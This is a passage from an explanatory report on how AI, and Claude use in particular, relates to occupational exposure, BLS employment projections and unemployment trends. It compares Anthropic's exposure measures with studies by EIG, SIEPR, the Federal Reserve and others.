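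For each pair, the models received up to five relevant passages from about 53,000 news articles and research abstracts, along with six facts about working conditions in the occupation, such as how often it requires face-to-face discussion. They then had to split the task into two to five parts and base the rating on whatever takes up most of the time. This prevents a task from counting as exposed just because AI could speed up a minor part, such as the paperwork after an inspection.

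One version of the index is the unweighted average of the seven ratings. In another, Mouchel and colleagues weighted the models so that their combined scores matched observed Claude use as closely as possible. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5 under each version and under the 2023 ratings, with different amounts of credit for software-dependent tasks.

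| Credit for software-dependent tasks | 2023 ratings | New index, simple average | New index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| A quarter | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Three-quarters | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Under the 2023 ratings, the share of covered workers counted as exposed ranges from about 4% to 57%, even when assumptions about what AI can do stay the same. If the blue area in Massenkoff and McCrory's chart gives full credit, it corresponds to the bottom row, which is the most generous. The new index varies less because its models put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the software-dependent class, compared with 41.4% in 2023.

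Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much weight to give to software nobody has built. But their own results partly show whether that software now exists or is still needed. In the version fitted to Claude use, 18% of the pairs with a β of 0.5 moved up to direct exposure. These include preparing legal briefs and analyzing competitors' prices, which a system with a web browser and office software can now speed up without anything else. Another 41%, such as inspecting construction sites and presenting cases to juries, moved down to no exposure.

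Some occupations' scores changed a great deal as a result. The score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, and the score for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89. General pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05, and court reporters, who had scored 0.96 in 2023, fell to 0.21. The score for legal work as a whole rose from 0.49 to 0.60. Business and financial work rose slightly, and the other 20 categories fell.

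With full credit, about 56% of the pairs count as exposed under the 2023 ratings and about 37% under the fitted index. This suggests that the chart's ceiling is more often too high than too low, but the result depends heavily on the instructions. The same seven models gave an average rating of 0.311 when they had the passages, the working conditions and the rule about the most time-consuming part, and 0.465 when they didn't. The 2023 average, 0.348, falls between the two.

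The newer ratings are still judgments by models, though the models had evidence to read. The models were also fairly small and might underestimate what more capable systems can do. No one with experience in the occupations checked the final ratings. Fitting the index to Claude use lowers it further, because 92% of tasks have a usage score of zero, so the fit favors the most conservative rater. The fitted index rates 304 of the tasks with enough Claude use to count, nearly a quarter of them, as unexposed. Many of these tasks include some writing or documentation but consist mostly of other work, so people can use Claude for them without halving the total time.

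### Where the ceiling may be too low

The 2023 scale cannot measure improvement beyond its top rating, because a task has a β of 1 whether a model halves the time it takes or does all of it unaided. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude could now work autonomously for hours in its products Claude Code, a programming agent, and Cowork. The scale does not distinguish between producing a blog post or article in chat or Cowork, where the median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, and producing one in Claude Code, where the median session contained a single human prompt.

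Few of the tasks that had a β of 0 in 2023 appear to have become feasible for a language model since then. Mouchel and colleagues' fitted index raised the scores of only 170 of 8,036 such pairs. It raised just 13 to direct exposure, and several of those looked like mistakes. One apparent mistake was maintaining a professional license, where the delay comes from the issuing authority rather than the paperwork.

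The ceiling is much too low as a measure of what AI in general could do, because the ratings cover only language models. Massenkoff and McCrory give operating farm machinery as an example of work beyond AI's reach. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (September 2026) estimates that physical tasks take up 34% of US working hours and that robots can perform three-quarters of these tasks, though mostly in limited settings. About 80% of working time goes to tasks exposed to robots or language models.

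The robot figures also show that a feasibility ceiling is a poor guide to adoption. Robots are cost-competitive with human labor for only 0.3% of job tasks, and Anthropic calculates that this share would take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices kept falling at their past rate. Price is a much smaller barrier for language models, but some tasks they could do still aren't worth the price, and neither β nor observed exposure includes the cost of using the model.

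In a survey that began in April 2026, Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. The researchers linked about 9,700 responses to the respondents' usage and compared the average estimate for each occupation with its observed and theoretical exposure. The users' estimates were higher than observed exposure, lower than theoretical exposure, and positively correlated with both.

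This does not show that the correct estimate is in the middle. The respondents used Claude regularly, and roughly 30% worked in computing, compared with 4% of US workers, so they may have had more success with AI than others in their occupations. They were also answering a stricter question than the 2023 raters, since a model can halve the time a task takes without being able to do the task alone. Close to 60% of respondents chose a higher band for the following year than for the present, and the expected increase was about the same in occupations with high and low exposure.

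### How Claude use changed in 2026

Observed exposure is based on Claude use from August and November 2025. Later in March 2026, Anthropic published an Economic Index report covering February 5 to 12, which gives an early indication of whether the gap was closing. Use of the Claude chat application had become more varied, with the ten most common tasks making up 19% of conversations, down from 24% in November. Much of the change had little to do with work. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42%, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on winter break.

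Coding was also moving from the chat application to the API, where Claude Code had become a large part of the traffic. Since August, the share of computer and mathematical tasks had risen by 14% in the API and fallen by 18% in the chat application. Claude Code splits programming work into smaller API calls, which the Index labels as separate tasks. One programming session can therefore supply several observations, so more tasks can pass observed exposure's threshold of 100 even if people do no more programming with Claude.

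The March 2026 formula would also count this traffic as fully automated, but Anthropic found that the automated share of API traffic fell sharply between November and February. The score would not reflect that decline. It could even rise as work moved from the chat application to the API, although people were working more collaboratively in both.

Two newer automated uses at least doubled their shares of API work in three months. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them. The other was automated trading, including monitoring markets and proposing investments. This growth could raise the scores of sales and finance occupations if it pushed more tasks over the threshold.

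According to the March report, about 49% of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks performed using Claude. This is a much looser measure than coverage. It counts a task once it appears in any of Anthropic's samples, so the figure doesn't fall if people later stop using Claude for that task. It also doesn't account for how much of the working day each task takes, or whether people handed the task over to Claude or worked on it with Claude. Claude was used for all four tasks of the invented job in the worked example above, so 100% of its tasks would count, but its coverage was 0.51. A job could have a quarter of its tasks in the data and still have a coverage of zero if none of those tasks reached 100 work-related observations.

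The 49% figure barely changed between November and February, because almost all the tasks in the new sample had appeared before. Claude's user base was growing, but the added use was mostly for familiar tasks. Three months is a short time, but the red area showed no sign yet of spreading quickly into new kinds of work.

For the Index's June 2026 report, Anthropic replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling. Tax-related conversations were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Observed exposure uses data from only one week in August and one in November, so it probably understates the use of Claude in tax preparation and other seasonal work.

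The June report also found that people gave Claude more freedom in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork. Claude's autonomy was 0.37 points higher on average on a scale from 1 to 5, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. Greater autonomy can raise observed exposure only by moving a task's score from 0.5 toward 1. Tasks that already count as fully automated cannot score any higher, even if Claude does more of the work.

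## Which occupations and workers scored highest and lowest

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any US occupation, at 74.5%. The table shows the ten highest-scoring occupations and the most automated task in each. Massenkoff and McCrory published this list, and Harici's *Anthropic study finds AI adoption remains well below its technical potential* repeats it.

| Occupation | Observed exposure | Most automated task |
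|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 74.5% | Writing, updating and maintaining software |
| Customer service representatives | 70.1% | Answering customers' questions, taking orders and handling complaints |
| Data entry keyers | 67.1% | Reading source documents and entering the data |
| Medical records specialists | 66.7% | Compiling, summarizing and coding patient data |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 64.8% | Reporting findings in charts and plain language |
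| Sales representatives, wholesale and manufacturing (except technical and scientific products) | 62.8% | Contacting customers to promote products and take orders |
| Financial and investment analysts | 57.2% | Analyzing financial information to forecast business and economic conditions |
| Software quality assurance analysts and testers | 51.9% | Modifying software to fix errors or improve performance |
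| Information security analysts | 48.6% | Assessing risks and testing the security of data processing |
| Computer user support specialists | 46.8% | Answering users' questions about software and hardware |

No task can score more than 1, so programmers could reach 74.5% only if the tasks that count toward their score take up at least 74.5% of their working time. One heavily automated task is rarely enough for that. Purely collaborative use counts at half weight, so the eight occupations above 50% must also have some automated use or API traffic.

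### Why these jobs rank highest

Massenkoff and McCrory attribute programmers' top ranking to the heavy use of Claude for coding. But once a task has 100 observations, more use doesn't raise the score, so programmers rank first because coding fills most of their job. Software developers, a much larger group, also write code but are not in the top ten. Their official job description includes more design and consultation, which probably lowers their score.

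Customer service representatives rank high largely because of API traffic, where Massenkoff and McCrory write that they increasingly see the occupation's main tasks. Much of this traffic probably comes from chatbots that companies have built on Claude. A chatbot can produce an observation for every customer it answers, while a representative on the phone would seldom stop to paste a complaint into a chat window. The formula also counts all of this traffic as fully automated. If people used Claude for the same tasks only collaboratively, the occupation could score no more than 50%, which would put it below software testers.

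Data entry keyers rank third, although their work makes up a tiny share of Claude use. Most of the job is reading documents and typing in their contents, a task that Massenkoff and McCrory found to be significantly automated.

The study doesn't explain the other seven scores, but most of these jobs involve turning one kind of text or data into another. Medical records specialists, for example, translate doctors' notes into standard codes. Claude use by people in other occupations may also raise some scores. A programmer who asks Claude to fix a bug could add to the count for software testers.

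According to *Which jobs are most exposed to AI?*, a web page that tabulates Anthropic's released data, 35 of 756 occupations score 40% or more. The 25 that follow the top ten are therefore within seven points of each other, and a change in one task could move an occupation many places. The ranking also depends on whose AI use is in the data. When Yin and Ogut adjusted a similar score to match the makeup of the workforce, office clerks and cashiers joined customer service representatives at the top.

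Among broad categories, office work scores almost as high as computing. *How AI will reshape work* (Yanatma, 2026) gives 35.8% for computer and mathematical work, 34.3% for office and administrative work, 28.4% for business and finance, and 26.9% for sales. The computing figure is higher than the 33% in the text of Anthropic's study, so the two may come from slightly different calculations.

### What a score of zero means

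About 30% of US workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders, dishwashers and dressing room attendants. Massenkoff and McCrory explain that these workers' tasks appeared too rarely in the Claude data to reach the threshold.

A language model can't wash dishes or pull a swimmer out of the water, so most tasks in these jobs would score zero however many people used Claude. But the jobs also involve some reading, writing and planning. A cook might ask an AI system to plan a menu, and a mechanic might describe a strange engine noise and ask what causes it. Those requests don't count toward the score if they go to another company's product or appear fewer than 100 times in the samples.

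The scores cover only language models, leaving out robots and self-service machines, and they record what people did with Claude in two weeks of 2025. They can't support the forecast in *Which Jobs Are Most at Risk From AI?* (Urwin, 2026), which takes scores of zero to mean that motorcycle mechanics, cooks and dishwashers are "the least likely to be automated."

A small occupation is also more likely to score zero than a large one whose workers use Claude just as often. Suppose one worker in 200 produces an observation of some task during the sample period. An occupation with a million workers would supply 5,000 observations and easily meet the minimum, while one with 10,000 workers would supply 50 and get no credit for the task.

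The released data fit this pattern. In the same tabulation, 411 of the 756 occupations (54%) score zero, but they employ only about 30% of workers. The average zero-score occupation therefore has a little over a third as many workers as the average occupation with a positive score. Part of the difference may come from the CPS, whose broader job codes can merge an occupation that scores zero with one that doesn't.

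### Who the most exposed workers are

Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of workers with the highest scores to the 30% who score zero. They used CPS responses from August to October 2022, the last three months before ChatGPT's release, so AI chatbots could not yet have changed who worked in which job. Harici gives the figures in more detail than the study's text does.

| | Zero-exposure group | Most exposed group |
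|---|---|---|
| Women | 38.8% | 54.4% |
| Average age | 41.0 | 42.9 |
| Average hourly pay | $22.23 | $32.69 |
| High school diploma or less | 52.1% | 20% |
| Bachelor's degree | 13.3% | 37.1% |
| Graduate degree | 4.5% | 17.4% |

The most exposed workers are 16 percentage points more likely to be female and earn 47% more. The share who are white is 11 points higher, and the share who are Asian is nearly double. The age difference is less than two years. Among the most exposed workers, 54.5% have a bachelor's or graduate degree, about three times the 17.8% in the comparison group. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* reported nearly four times the share of college graduates, but that ratio is for graduate degrees only.

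The exposed group includes both well-paid financial analysts and data entry keyers, so its averages cover a wide range of workers. The comparison also leaves out the 45% of workers whose scores are above zero but below the top quarter, so it doesn't show how the most exposed workers differ from the typical American worker. Everyone in an occupation gets the same score, so the figures can't show whether women's jobs are more exposed than those of men with the same job title. Urwin suggests that women are more exposed because they get stuck in lower-level jobs that are easier to automate. Massenkoff and McCrory did not test that explanation, and the exposed group's higher pay is some evidence against it.

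### Why the differences matter for later comparisons

A difference-in-differences comparison works only if the two groups' unemployment rates would have moved together without AI, and the rates of groups this different often don't. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among less exposed workers, who were more likely to have jobs they had to do in person.

Even an event that changes both groups' unemployment rates by the same proportion can look like an effect of AI, or hide one. Suppose unemployment is 3% among exposed workers and 5% among unexposed workers, and a recession raises both rates by half, to 4.5% and 7.5%. The exposed group's rate has risen by 1.5 points and the other group's by 2.5, so the method would suggest that AI had reduced exposed workers' unemployment by one point. If AI had also raised their rate by one point, the two effects would cancel out and the estimate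 would be zero.

Researchers can adjust for education, age and sex, but the groups overlap too little for this to solve the problem. Fewer than 5% of workers in the zero-exposure group have a graduate degree, and those who do may be unusual in other ways. Adjustment also can't remove the differences in how bartending and programming respond to interest rates or a collapse in tourism. Other office workers are more similar to programmers, but AI may be affecting them too.

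AI could also affect workers in the zero-exposure group indirectly. If office workers lost their jobs and stopped eating out, cooks and bartenders would lose work too. Unemployment would then rise in both groups, and comparing them would understate the damage.

### The check against official job projections

Massenkoff and McCrory also compared observed exposure with projections from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which estimates every year how employment in each occupation will change over the following decade. In the projections for 2024 to 2034, each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure went with 0.6 percentage points less growth, in a regression that gave more weight to occupations with more workers. Massenkoff and McCrory call the relationship "slight" but say it provides some validation, because labor market analysts made the projections independently. They found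 no such link with the 2023 ratings (β) alone.

At that rate, an occupation with the programmers' score would grow 4.5 percentage points less over ten years than one that scores zero. That gap is larger than the 3.1% growth the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects in total employment, but projections for individual occupations vary far more. The study's chart hides this variation because it plots averages for 25 groups of occupations. The figures below are for five of the ten highest-scoring occupations. They come from the BLS's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) and, for programmers and user support specialists, from TechInformed, a technology news site.

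| Occupation | Observed exposure | Projected change in employment, 2024–34 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 74.5% | −6% |
| Customer service representatives | 70.1% | −5.5% |
| Medical records specialists | 66.7% | +7.1% |
| Information security analysts | 48.6% | +28.5% |
| Computer user support specialists | 46.8% | −4% |

Customer service representatives affect the regression about 15 times as much as information security analysts, because there are about 2.8 million representatives and fewer than 200,000 analysts.

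Observed exposure is linked to projected job growth and β is not, probably because the usage data lower the scores of some growing fields. Management and engineering have very high theoretical exposure, 91.3% and 84.8% in Yanatma's figures, but observed exposure in architecture and engineering is only about 5% of the theoretical figure. In its *Employment Projections* (2026), the BLS expects both fields to grow faster than average from 2025 to 2035. It expects office work, which scores high on both measures, to shrink by 4.0%. Computing also scores high on both, yet the BLS expects it to grow by 7.3%, which helps explain why the link is so weak.

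Part of the link between low exposure and faster projected job growth may have nothing to do with AI. The BLS expects healthcare support jobs to grow faster than any other category, by 13.3%, mainly because the population is aging. These jobs have low exposure to language models because they consist largely of physical care.

### How much the projections can confirm

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projections are less independent of exposure scores than Massenkoff and McCrory suggest. The BLS poster *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment* describes how staff used published exposure scores, including those of Eloundou and colleagues, to choose which occupations to research, and then adjusted some projections for AI. The shared ratings can't have created the link between observed exposure and projected growth on their own, since β alone shows no link with the projections. But BLS analysts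 already expected chatbots to reduce the need for customer service representatives, so the agreement is partly because they and Anthropic's economists had noticed the same trend.

Another reason for doubt is that, as Massenkoff and McCrory write in their introduction, past BLS projections added little to a linear extrapolation of earlier trends. If so, the regression may show mainly that people use Claude for work that was already in decline. According to the BLS poster, automation has been reducing demand for many office jobs for years. In its newer projections for 2025 to 2035, the BLS expects employment of data entry keyers to fall 26%, but TechInformed reports that the BLS attributes this to both AI and older technologies, such as software that reads scanned text. A more demanding test would check whether observed exposure still predicts slower growth among occupations that had been growing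 at the same rate before ChatGPT.

The Indicator from Planet Money (2026), a podcast from the US broadcaster NPR, was more positive about the projections, reporting that they correctly predict whether an occupation will grow or shrink nearly 70% of the time and add value beyond the trend. Occupations in the top third of projected growth grew by an average of 57% over two decades, compared with 12% for the bottom third. This doesn't necessarily contradict Massenkoff and McCrory, because the improvement over the trend could still be small. A 70% success rate is also less impressive than it sounds, since most occupations grow when the whole economy does.

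The projections are weakest on sudden technological change. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, explain that the BLS assumes technology will advance at its historical pace and adjusts for a new technology only when the evidence is clear. Their example of a successful adjustment is photographic process workers, who developed film. As digital cameras spread, the BLS projected that their employment would fall by 23.6% from 2004 to 2014. It fell by 67%, from 86,300 jobs to 28,800, almost three times the projected decline. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, finds that the projections generally understate changes in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three.

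Customer service may be another such case. The Daily Herald reported that the number of representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, almost as much as the BLS had projected for the whole decade. One year of data isn't enough to tell whether AI, offshoring or weak demand caused the decline. Across 18 occupations that the BLS had flagged as exposed to AI, employment fell by only 0.2% that year while total employment rose by 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026).

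Comparing observed exposure with newer Bureau of Labor Statistics projections would be a more circular test. In August 2026 the agency published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which sorts occupations into four levels of relative exposure. TechInformed reports that the categories draw on five outside sources, one of them based on Claude use. The agency also used estimates of AI exposure to decide which occupations to research for its 2025–35 projections, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. If Claude data influence future projections, observed exposure could match them more closely without being any better at predicting which jobs will disappear.

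## Unemployment in exposed occupations since ChatGPT

If AI were putting people out of work, unemployment should have risen more among programmers and customer service representatives than among cooks and lifeguards. Massenkoff and McCrory looked for this pattern in CPS data from 2016 onward by measuring how the gap in unemployment rates between the most exposed quarter of workers and the zero-exposure group changed after ChatGPT's release.

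Unemployment rates for the most exposed workers and the zero-exposure group have moved similarly since the pandemic. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate for the most exposed workers has risen slightly relative to the other group's, but the average increase is too small to distinguish from zero.

Massenkoff and McCrory repeated the test with different definitions of "exposed", from the top half of workers to the top 5%. The estimates were flat or negative, meaning that exposed workers' unemployment had held steady or fallen relative to other workers'. If AI were destroying jobs in proportion to its use, the estimate should have grown as the group narrowed to the most exposed occupations. But narrower groups contain fewer survey respondents, so their estimates are less precise.

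They also looked separately at workers aged 22 to 25 in the CPS and found that unemployment in exposed occupations was flat. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first* points out that the CPS has a much smaller sample than the payroll data other researchers have used, which limits what it can show about narrow age groups such as this one.

As a last check, the two economists replaced the survey answers with Department of Labor data on people claiming unemployment insurance, and again found no clear effect. But claims data leave out the self-employed, people who quickly find another job, and young workers who haven't earned enough to qualify, according to California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), which follows such claims month by month.

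### Why the study used unemployment, and whom it misses

Other researchers have looked for AI's effects in job postings, employment, or the mix of occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory chose unemployment because it is the most direct sign of harm, since an unemployed person wants a job and hasn't found one. A fall in postings for one exposed job may not hurt anybody if a related job has more openings. They argue that most harmful effects of AI on the labor market should include a period of higher unemployment while displaced workers look for other work.

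But official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are actively looking for work, as TechInformed notes. A bookkeeper who loses her job and retires early leaves the labor force, and the unemployment rate doesn't rise. In November 2026, for example, unemployment fell to 4.0%, but Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the fall to people leaving the labor force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year. If those 1 million people had stayed and looked for work without success, the rate would have been about 4.6%. Retirement and lower immigration can also shrink the labor force, so its decline is not itself evidence about AI.

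EIG checked whether exposed workers were leaving the labor force by calculating each worker's probability of being outside it a year later. The most exposed fifth of workers were the least likely to leave, and their exit rate had been roughly flat since 2022. The study appeared in August 2025, before most of the recent decline in the labor force.

A bigger gap in the test is that it leaves out people who have never worked, because they have no occupation to score. For *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists Ahn and Carollo searched each unemployed person's other CPS interviews for an occupation. They still could not place about 5% of the unemployed, nearly all of them new to the labor force. The national unemployment rate rose by 0.7 percentage points between November 2022 and May 2026, and people without a score accounted for about 0.2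 points of that, or more than a quarter.

Young people who stay out of the labor force, such as students who stay in school instead of starting work, don't add to unemployment in any occupation. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen mainly because fewer people were moving straight into jobs from outside the labor force, rather than because of layoffs.

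The test also misses people who change occupations. A programmer who becomes a bartender still counts as employed, perhaps at half the pay. If he then loses the bartending job, the CPS records him as an unemployed bartender, which raises unemployment in the zero-exposure group. EIG found no sign that such moves were common. Exposed workers changed occupations more often than others did, but less often than before the pandemic, and their moves into less exposed occupations were well below the 2018 level.

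Finally, Massenkoff and McCrory would not attribute an equal rise in both groups to AI, on the grounds that AI still leaves many tasks unaffected and its effects should be uneven. EIG describes a case in which the effects are uneven but fall on less exposed workers. Suppose a firm has one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones, and AI saves the skilled worker a third of her time. The firm could give her a colleague's work and dismiss the colleague, so the exposed worker would keep her job while a less exposed worker lost one to AI. If this happened often, AI could even appear in this test to be reducing unemployment among exposed workers relative to others. EIG looked for this in employment by industry and found that industries with the most exposed workers had grown steadily since the pandemic.

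### Which workers AI should affect first

The test assumes that AI will hurt workers with the highest average exposure first. Economic theory gives several reasons to doubt this, and Massenkoff and McCrory cite three papers on the question.

Gans and Goldfarb (2025) use an "O-ring" model of automation, in which one badly done task can ruin the whole product. In a job like this, automating some tasks lets the worker concentrate on the rest and do them better, which can make the worker more valuable. If the model is right, employment might fall only once AI has reached every task to some degree.

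Hampole and colleagues (2025) argue that higher average exposure reduces demand for workers, but less so when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can then use the time saved for their other tasks.

Autor and Thompson (2025) focus on how much expertise a job's remaining tasks require. As Ahn and Carollo summarize the finding, automating a job's expert tasks tends to lower wages but increase employment, because more people can then do the job. Automating the simple tasks tends to raise wages but reduce employment, because the remaining work is harder and fewer people are qualified to do it.

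These theories can give different predictions for two jobs that the test groups together because both score 0.5. In the first job, people use Claude collaboratively for every task. In the second, they hand half of the work to Claude and do the rest without it. The O-ring model and Hampole and colleagues both suggest that the first job is at greater risk, since its worker has no untouched tasks to concentrate on. For Autor and Thompson, the effect on the second job would depend on whether the half handed over was the difficult half.

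Massenkoff and McCrory chose average exposure because it was simple and they were most concerned about large effects. They add that a fixed threshold might work better than the top quarter if AI advances quickly. The most exposed group always contains a quarter of workers, so it would leave out some heavily affected workers if coverage became high in half of all jobs.

The O-ring model also affects how to interpret the flat result. In July 2026, McCrory wrote that Claude did not handle all the tasks of any occupation in O\*NET. If employment falls only when AI takes over an occupation's last task, unemployment should not have risen yet in any occupation, however much of the work AI was already doing. It could then rise quickly, with little warning in earlier years.

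### How large an effect the test could detect

Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their test could detect an increase of about 1 percentage point in exposed workers' unemployment relative to the other group's. They call this a ballpark figure, which will change as new data come in. They derive it from the confidence interval around their estimate, the range of true effects that the data can't easily rule out. An increase of half a point could well have occurred without the test detecting it.

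The US labor force is about 170 million people, so the most exposed quarter is about 42.5 million, and one percentage point of that group is 425,000 people. If AI had put 200,000 workers in that group out of work and they were all still looking for jobs, this test would probably have missed it.

Layoffs that employers openly attribute to AI are far below that limit. Outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 55,000 such job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, according to an Oxford Economics report described by Fortune (2026). Even if all of those workers had been in the most exposed group and none had found a new job, the group's unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.13 percentage points. The count may also be too high. Oxford Economics suspects that some firms blame AI to make layoffs sound like good news, and Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center,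 says blaming AI lets firms avoid telling investors about trouble with tariffs or falling immigration.

Massenkoff and McCrory describe two scenarios that the test could detect easily. In one, employers lay off every worker in the top tenth of exposure. That tenth makes up 40% of the most exposed quarter (10 / 25), so the quarter's unemployment rate would rise from 3% to about 43%. The national rate would rise from 4% to about 13%. These are round figures. Allowing for workers in the top tenth who are already unemployed gives about 42% for the exposed quarter and a little under 14% for the country.

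The other scenario is a "Great Recession for white-collar workers." National unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% during the 2007–2009 recession, and a similar doubling among the most exposed workers would raise their rate from 3% to 6%.

| Scenario | Unemployment in the most exposed quarter | Additional unemployed people | National unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest detectable increase | 3% to 4% | 425,000 | 4% to 4.25% |
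| Great Recession for white-collar workers | 3% to 6% | 1.3 million | 4% to 4.75% |
| Every worker in the top tenth laid off | 3% to 43% | about 16.5 million | 4% to about 13% |

The middle row best shows why it helps to compare groups. A recession as severe for office workers as 2008 was for the whole country would raise national unemployment by only three-quarters of a percentage point, which could be mistaken for an ordinary slowdown. In the comparison between groups, the increase would be three times the detection limit.

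The 1-point limit applies to an average over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, which makes recent changes harder to detect. If exposed workers' unemployment had been unaffected for two years and then jumped by 2 points, the three-year average would rise by two-thirds of a point. The study also plots the gap over time, so a jump that large might still have been visible.

An effect limited to a few occupations would also be diluted. If unemployment rose by 2.5 points among the most exposed tenth of all workers and not at all in the rest of the exposed quarter, the quarter's average would rise by 1 point. The test with a 95th-percentile cutoff partly addresses this, and it also showed no increase.

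### Studies by the Yale Budget Lab and EIG

In October 2025, the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution looked instead at whether the mix of occupations was changing unusually fast, as they would expect if AI were restructuring the economy. They found that it wasn't. This approach can detect people changing occupations, which an unemployment rate cannot. According to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*, the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed largely steady since ChatGPT's release. The researchers also found no sign that more of the unemployed were coming from exposed jobs.

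The Budget Lab reached much the same conclusion in early 2026. Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* reports that highly exposed workers were not staying unemployed longer than before. In June, *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the Budget Lab still found no major unemployment from AI and considered its impact similar to that of the early internet.

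EIG's 2025 study is closer to the Anthropic test because it also compared unemployment rates in the CPS. Between 2022 and the start of 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. In *What is really happening to jobs?* (summer 2026), the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) extended this analysis using EIG's code. It found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 points among the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

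SIEPR concludes that unemployment is rising among exposed workers but no faster than among the least exposed. That is true of the whole period since 2022, but the change between the two studies is less reassuring. In a little over a year, the measured increase in unemployment grew by 0.47 percentage points for the most exposed group and shrank slightly for the least exposed. In the earlier study, unemployment had risen by over half a point less for the most exposed group, but that gap had almost disappeared by the later one. Data revisions could explain part of the change.

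The result also depends on how researchers measure exposure. EIG's main figures use a 2021 measure by Felten, Raj and Seamans, who asked online workers how about 10 applications of AI related to various human abilities. Under this measure, the most exposed occupations include genetic counselors and financial examiners.

 

When EIG instead used GPT-4's 2023 ratings, which underlie theoretical exposure (β), unemployment among the most exposed workers rose by about 0.2 points relative to everyone else between 2022–23 and 2024–25. Another measure based on a language model's judgments showed a relative rise of about 0.3 points. EIG considered these differences very small, and both would be well below the Anthropic test's detection limit.

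### Evidence of a rise in the most exposed jobs

Ahn and Carollo found a larger difference in CPS data up to May 2026. They also used the 2023 ratings, but divided workers by fixed thresholds rather than into equal groups. Their top group consists of workers in occupations where at least 75% of tasks are exposed. It contains only 4% of the labor force, including software developers, bookkeepers and data entry keyers. Unemployment in this group rose by 1.4 percentage points after late 2022, compared with 0.6 points in the next-highest group and 0.4 points in the two lowest.

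| Study | Period | Most exposed group | Increase (points) | Least exposed group | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIG | 2022 to early 2025 | Top fifth | 0.30 | Bottom fifth | 0.94 |
| SIEPR | 2022 to 2026 | Top fifth | 0.77 | Bottom fifth | 0.85 |
| Ahn and Carollo | Late 2022 to May 2026 | Top 4% | 1.4 | Bottom 34% | 0.4 |

Most of the increase came from slower hiring. Unemployed people in the top group became much less likely to find a job in a given month, while the job-loss rate rose only a little more than elsewhere. Ahn and Carollo point out that less exposed workers usually suffer more in a weak economy, so a general slowdown should have produced the opposite pattern.

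This doesn't necessarily contradict the Anthropic result. Ahn and Carollo's top two groups together make up 23% of the labor force, close to the quarter that Massenkoff and McCrory used. The average increase across both groups is about 0.7 points, or 0.3 points more than in the lowest group. A test that can detect only differences of 1 point or more would probably miss that. It is harder to explain why Massenkoff and McCrory also found no increase among the top 5% of workers. The two measures select different occupations, and the Federal Reserve study includes later data, but it is not certain that either difference is the reason.

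Ahn and Carollo's comparison also depends on how they treat people who have never worked. When they assigned these people scores based on workers with similar education and demographics, the increase in the lowest group went from 0.4 to 0.9 points, halving its difference from the top group.

Even if the increase is real, AI may not be the whole cause. Software developers dominate the top group, and SIEPR notes that rising interest rates and pandemic over-hiring could also have reduced hiring in exposed occupations. In a separate analysis, Ahn and Carollo account for industry and general economic conditions and still attribute most of the widening gap in people's chances of finding work to AI. They estimate that language models have raised the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that remains when the economy is neither booming nor in a slump, by about 0.2 percentage points, "albeit with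 considerable uncertainty." That would be roughly 340,000 people. They also found that hiring of exposed workers recovered somewhat in the first half of 2026.

California Policy Lab found no statewide surge in unemployment insurance claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. But claims from college-educated workers in those occupations had increased after ChatGPT's release and stayed high, and claims from exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area had risen sharply. Claims from exposed workers were also particularly high in the technology sector, so a downturn in that industry could account for much of the pattern. In the latest figures, for October, claims from workers who were highly exposed by the tracker's measure of Claude use fell by about 2%, to 64,500.

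### McCrory's July 2026 update and Amodei's forecasts

In a July 2026 essay on X, McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reported that he had rerun the comparison with newer official data. Unemployment had still not worsened for workers whose jobs include many tasks that Claude automates, compared with other workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, quotes his forecast: "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", or at least not because of AI.

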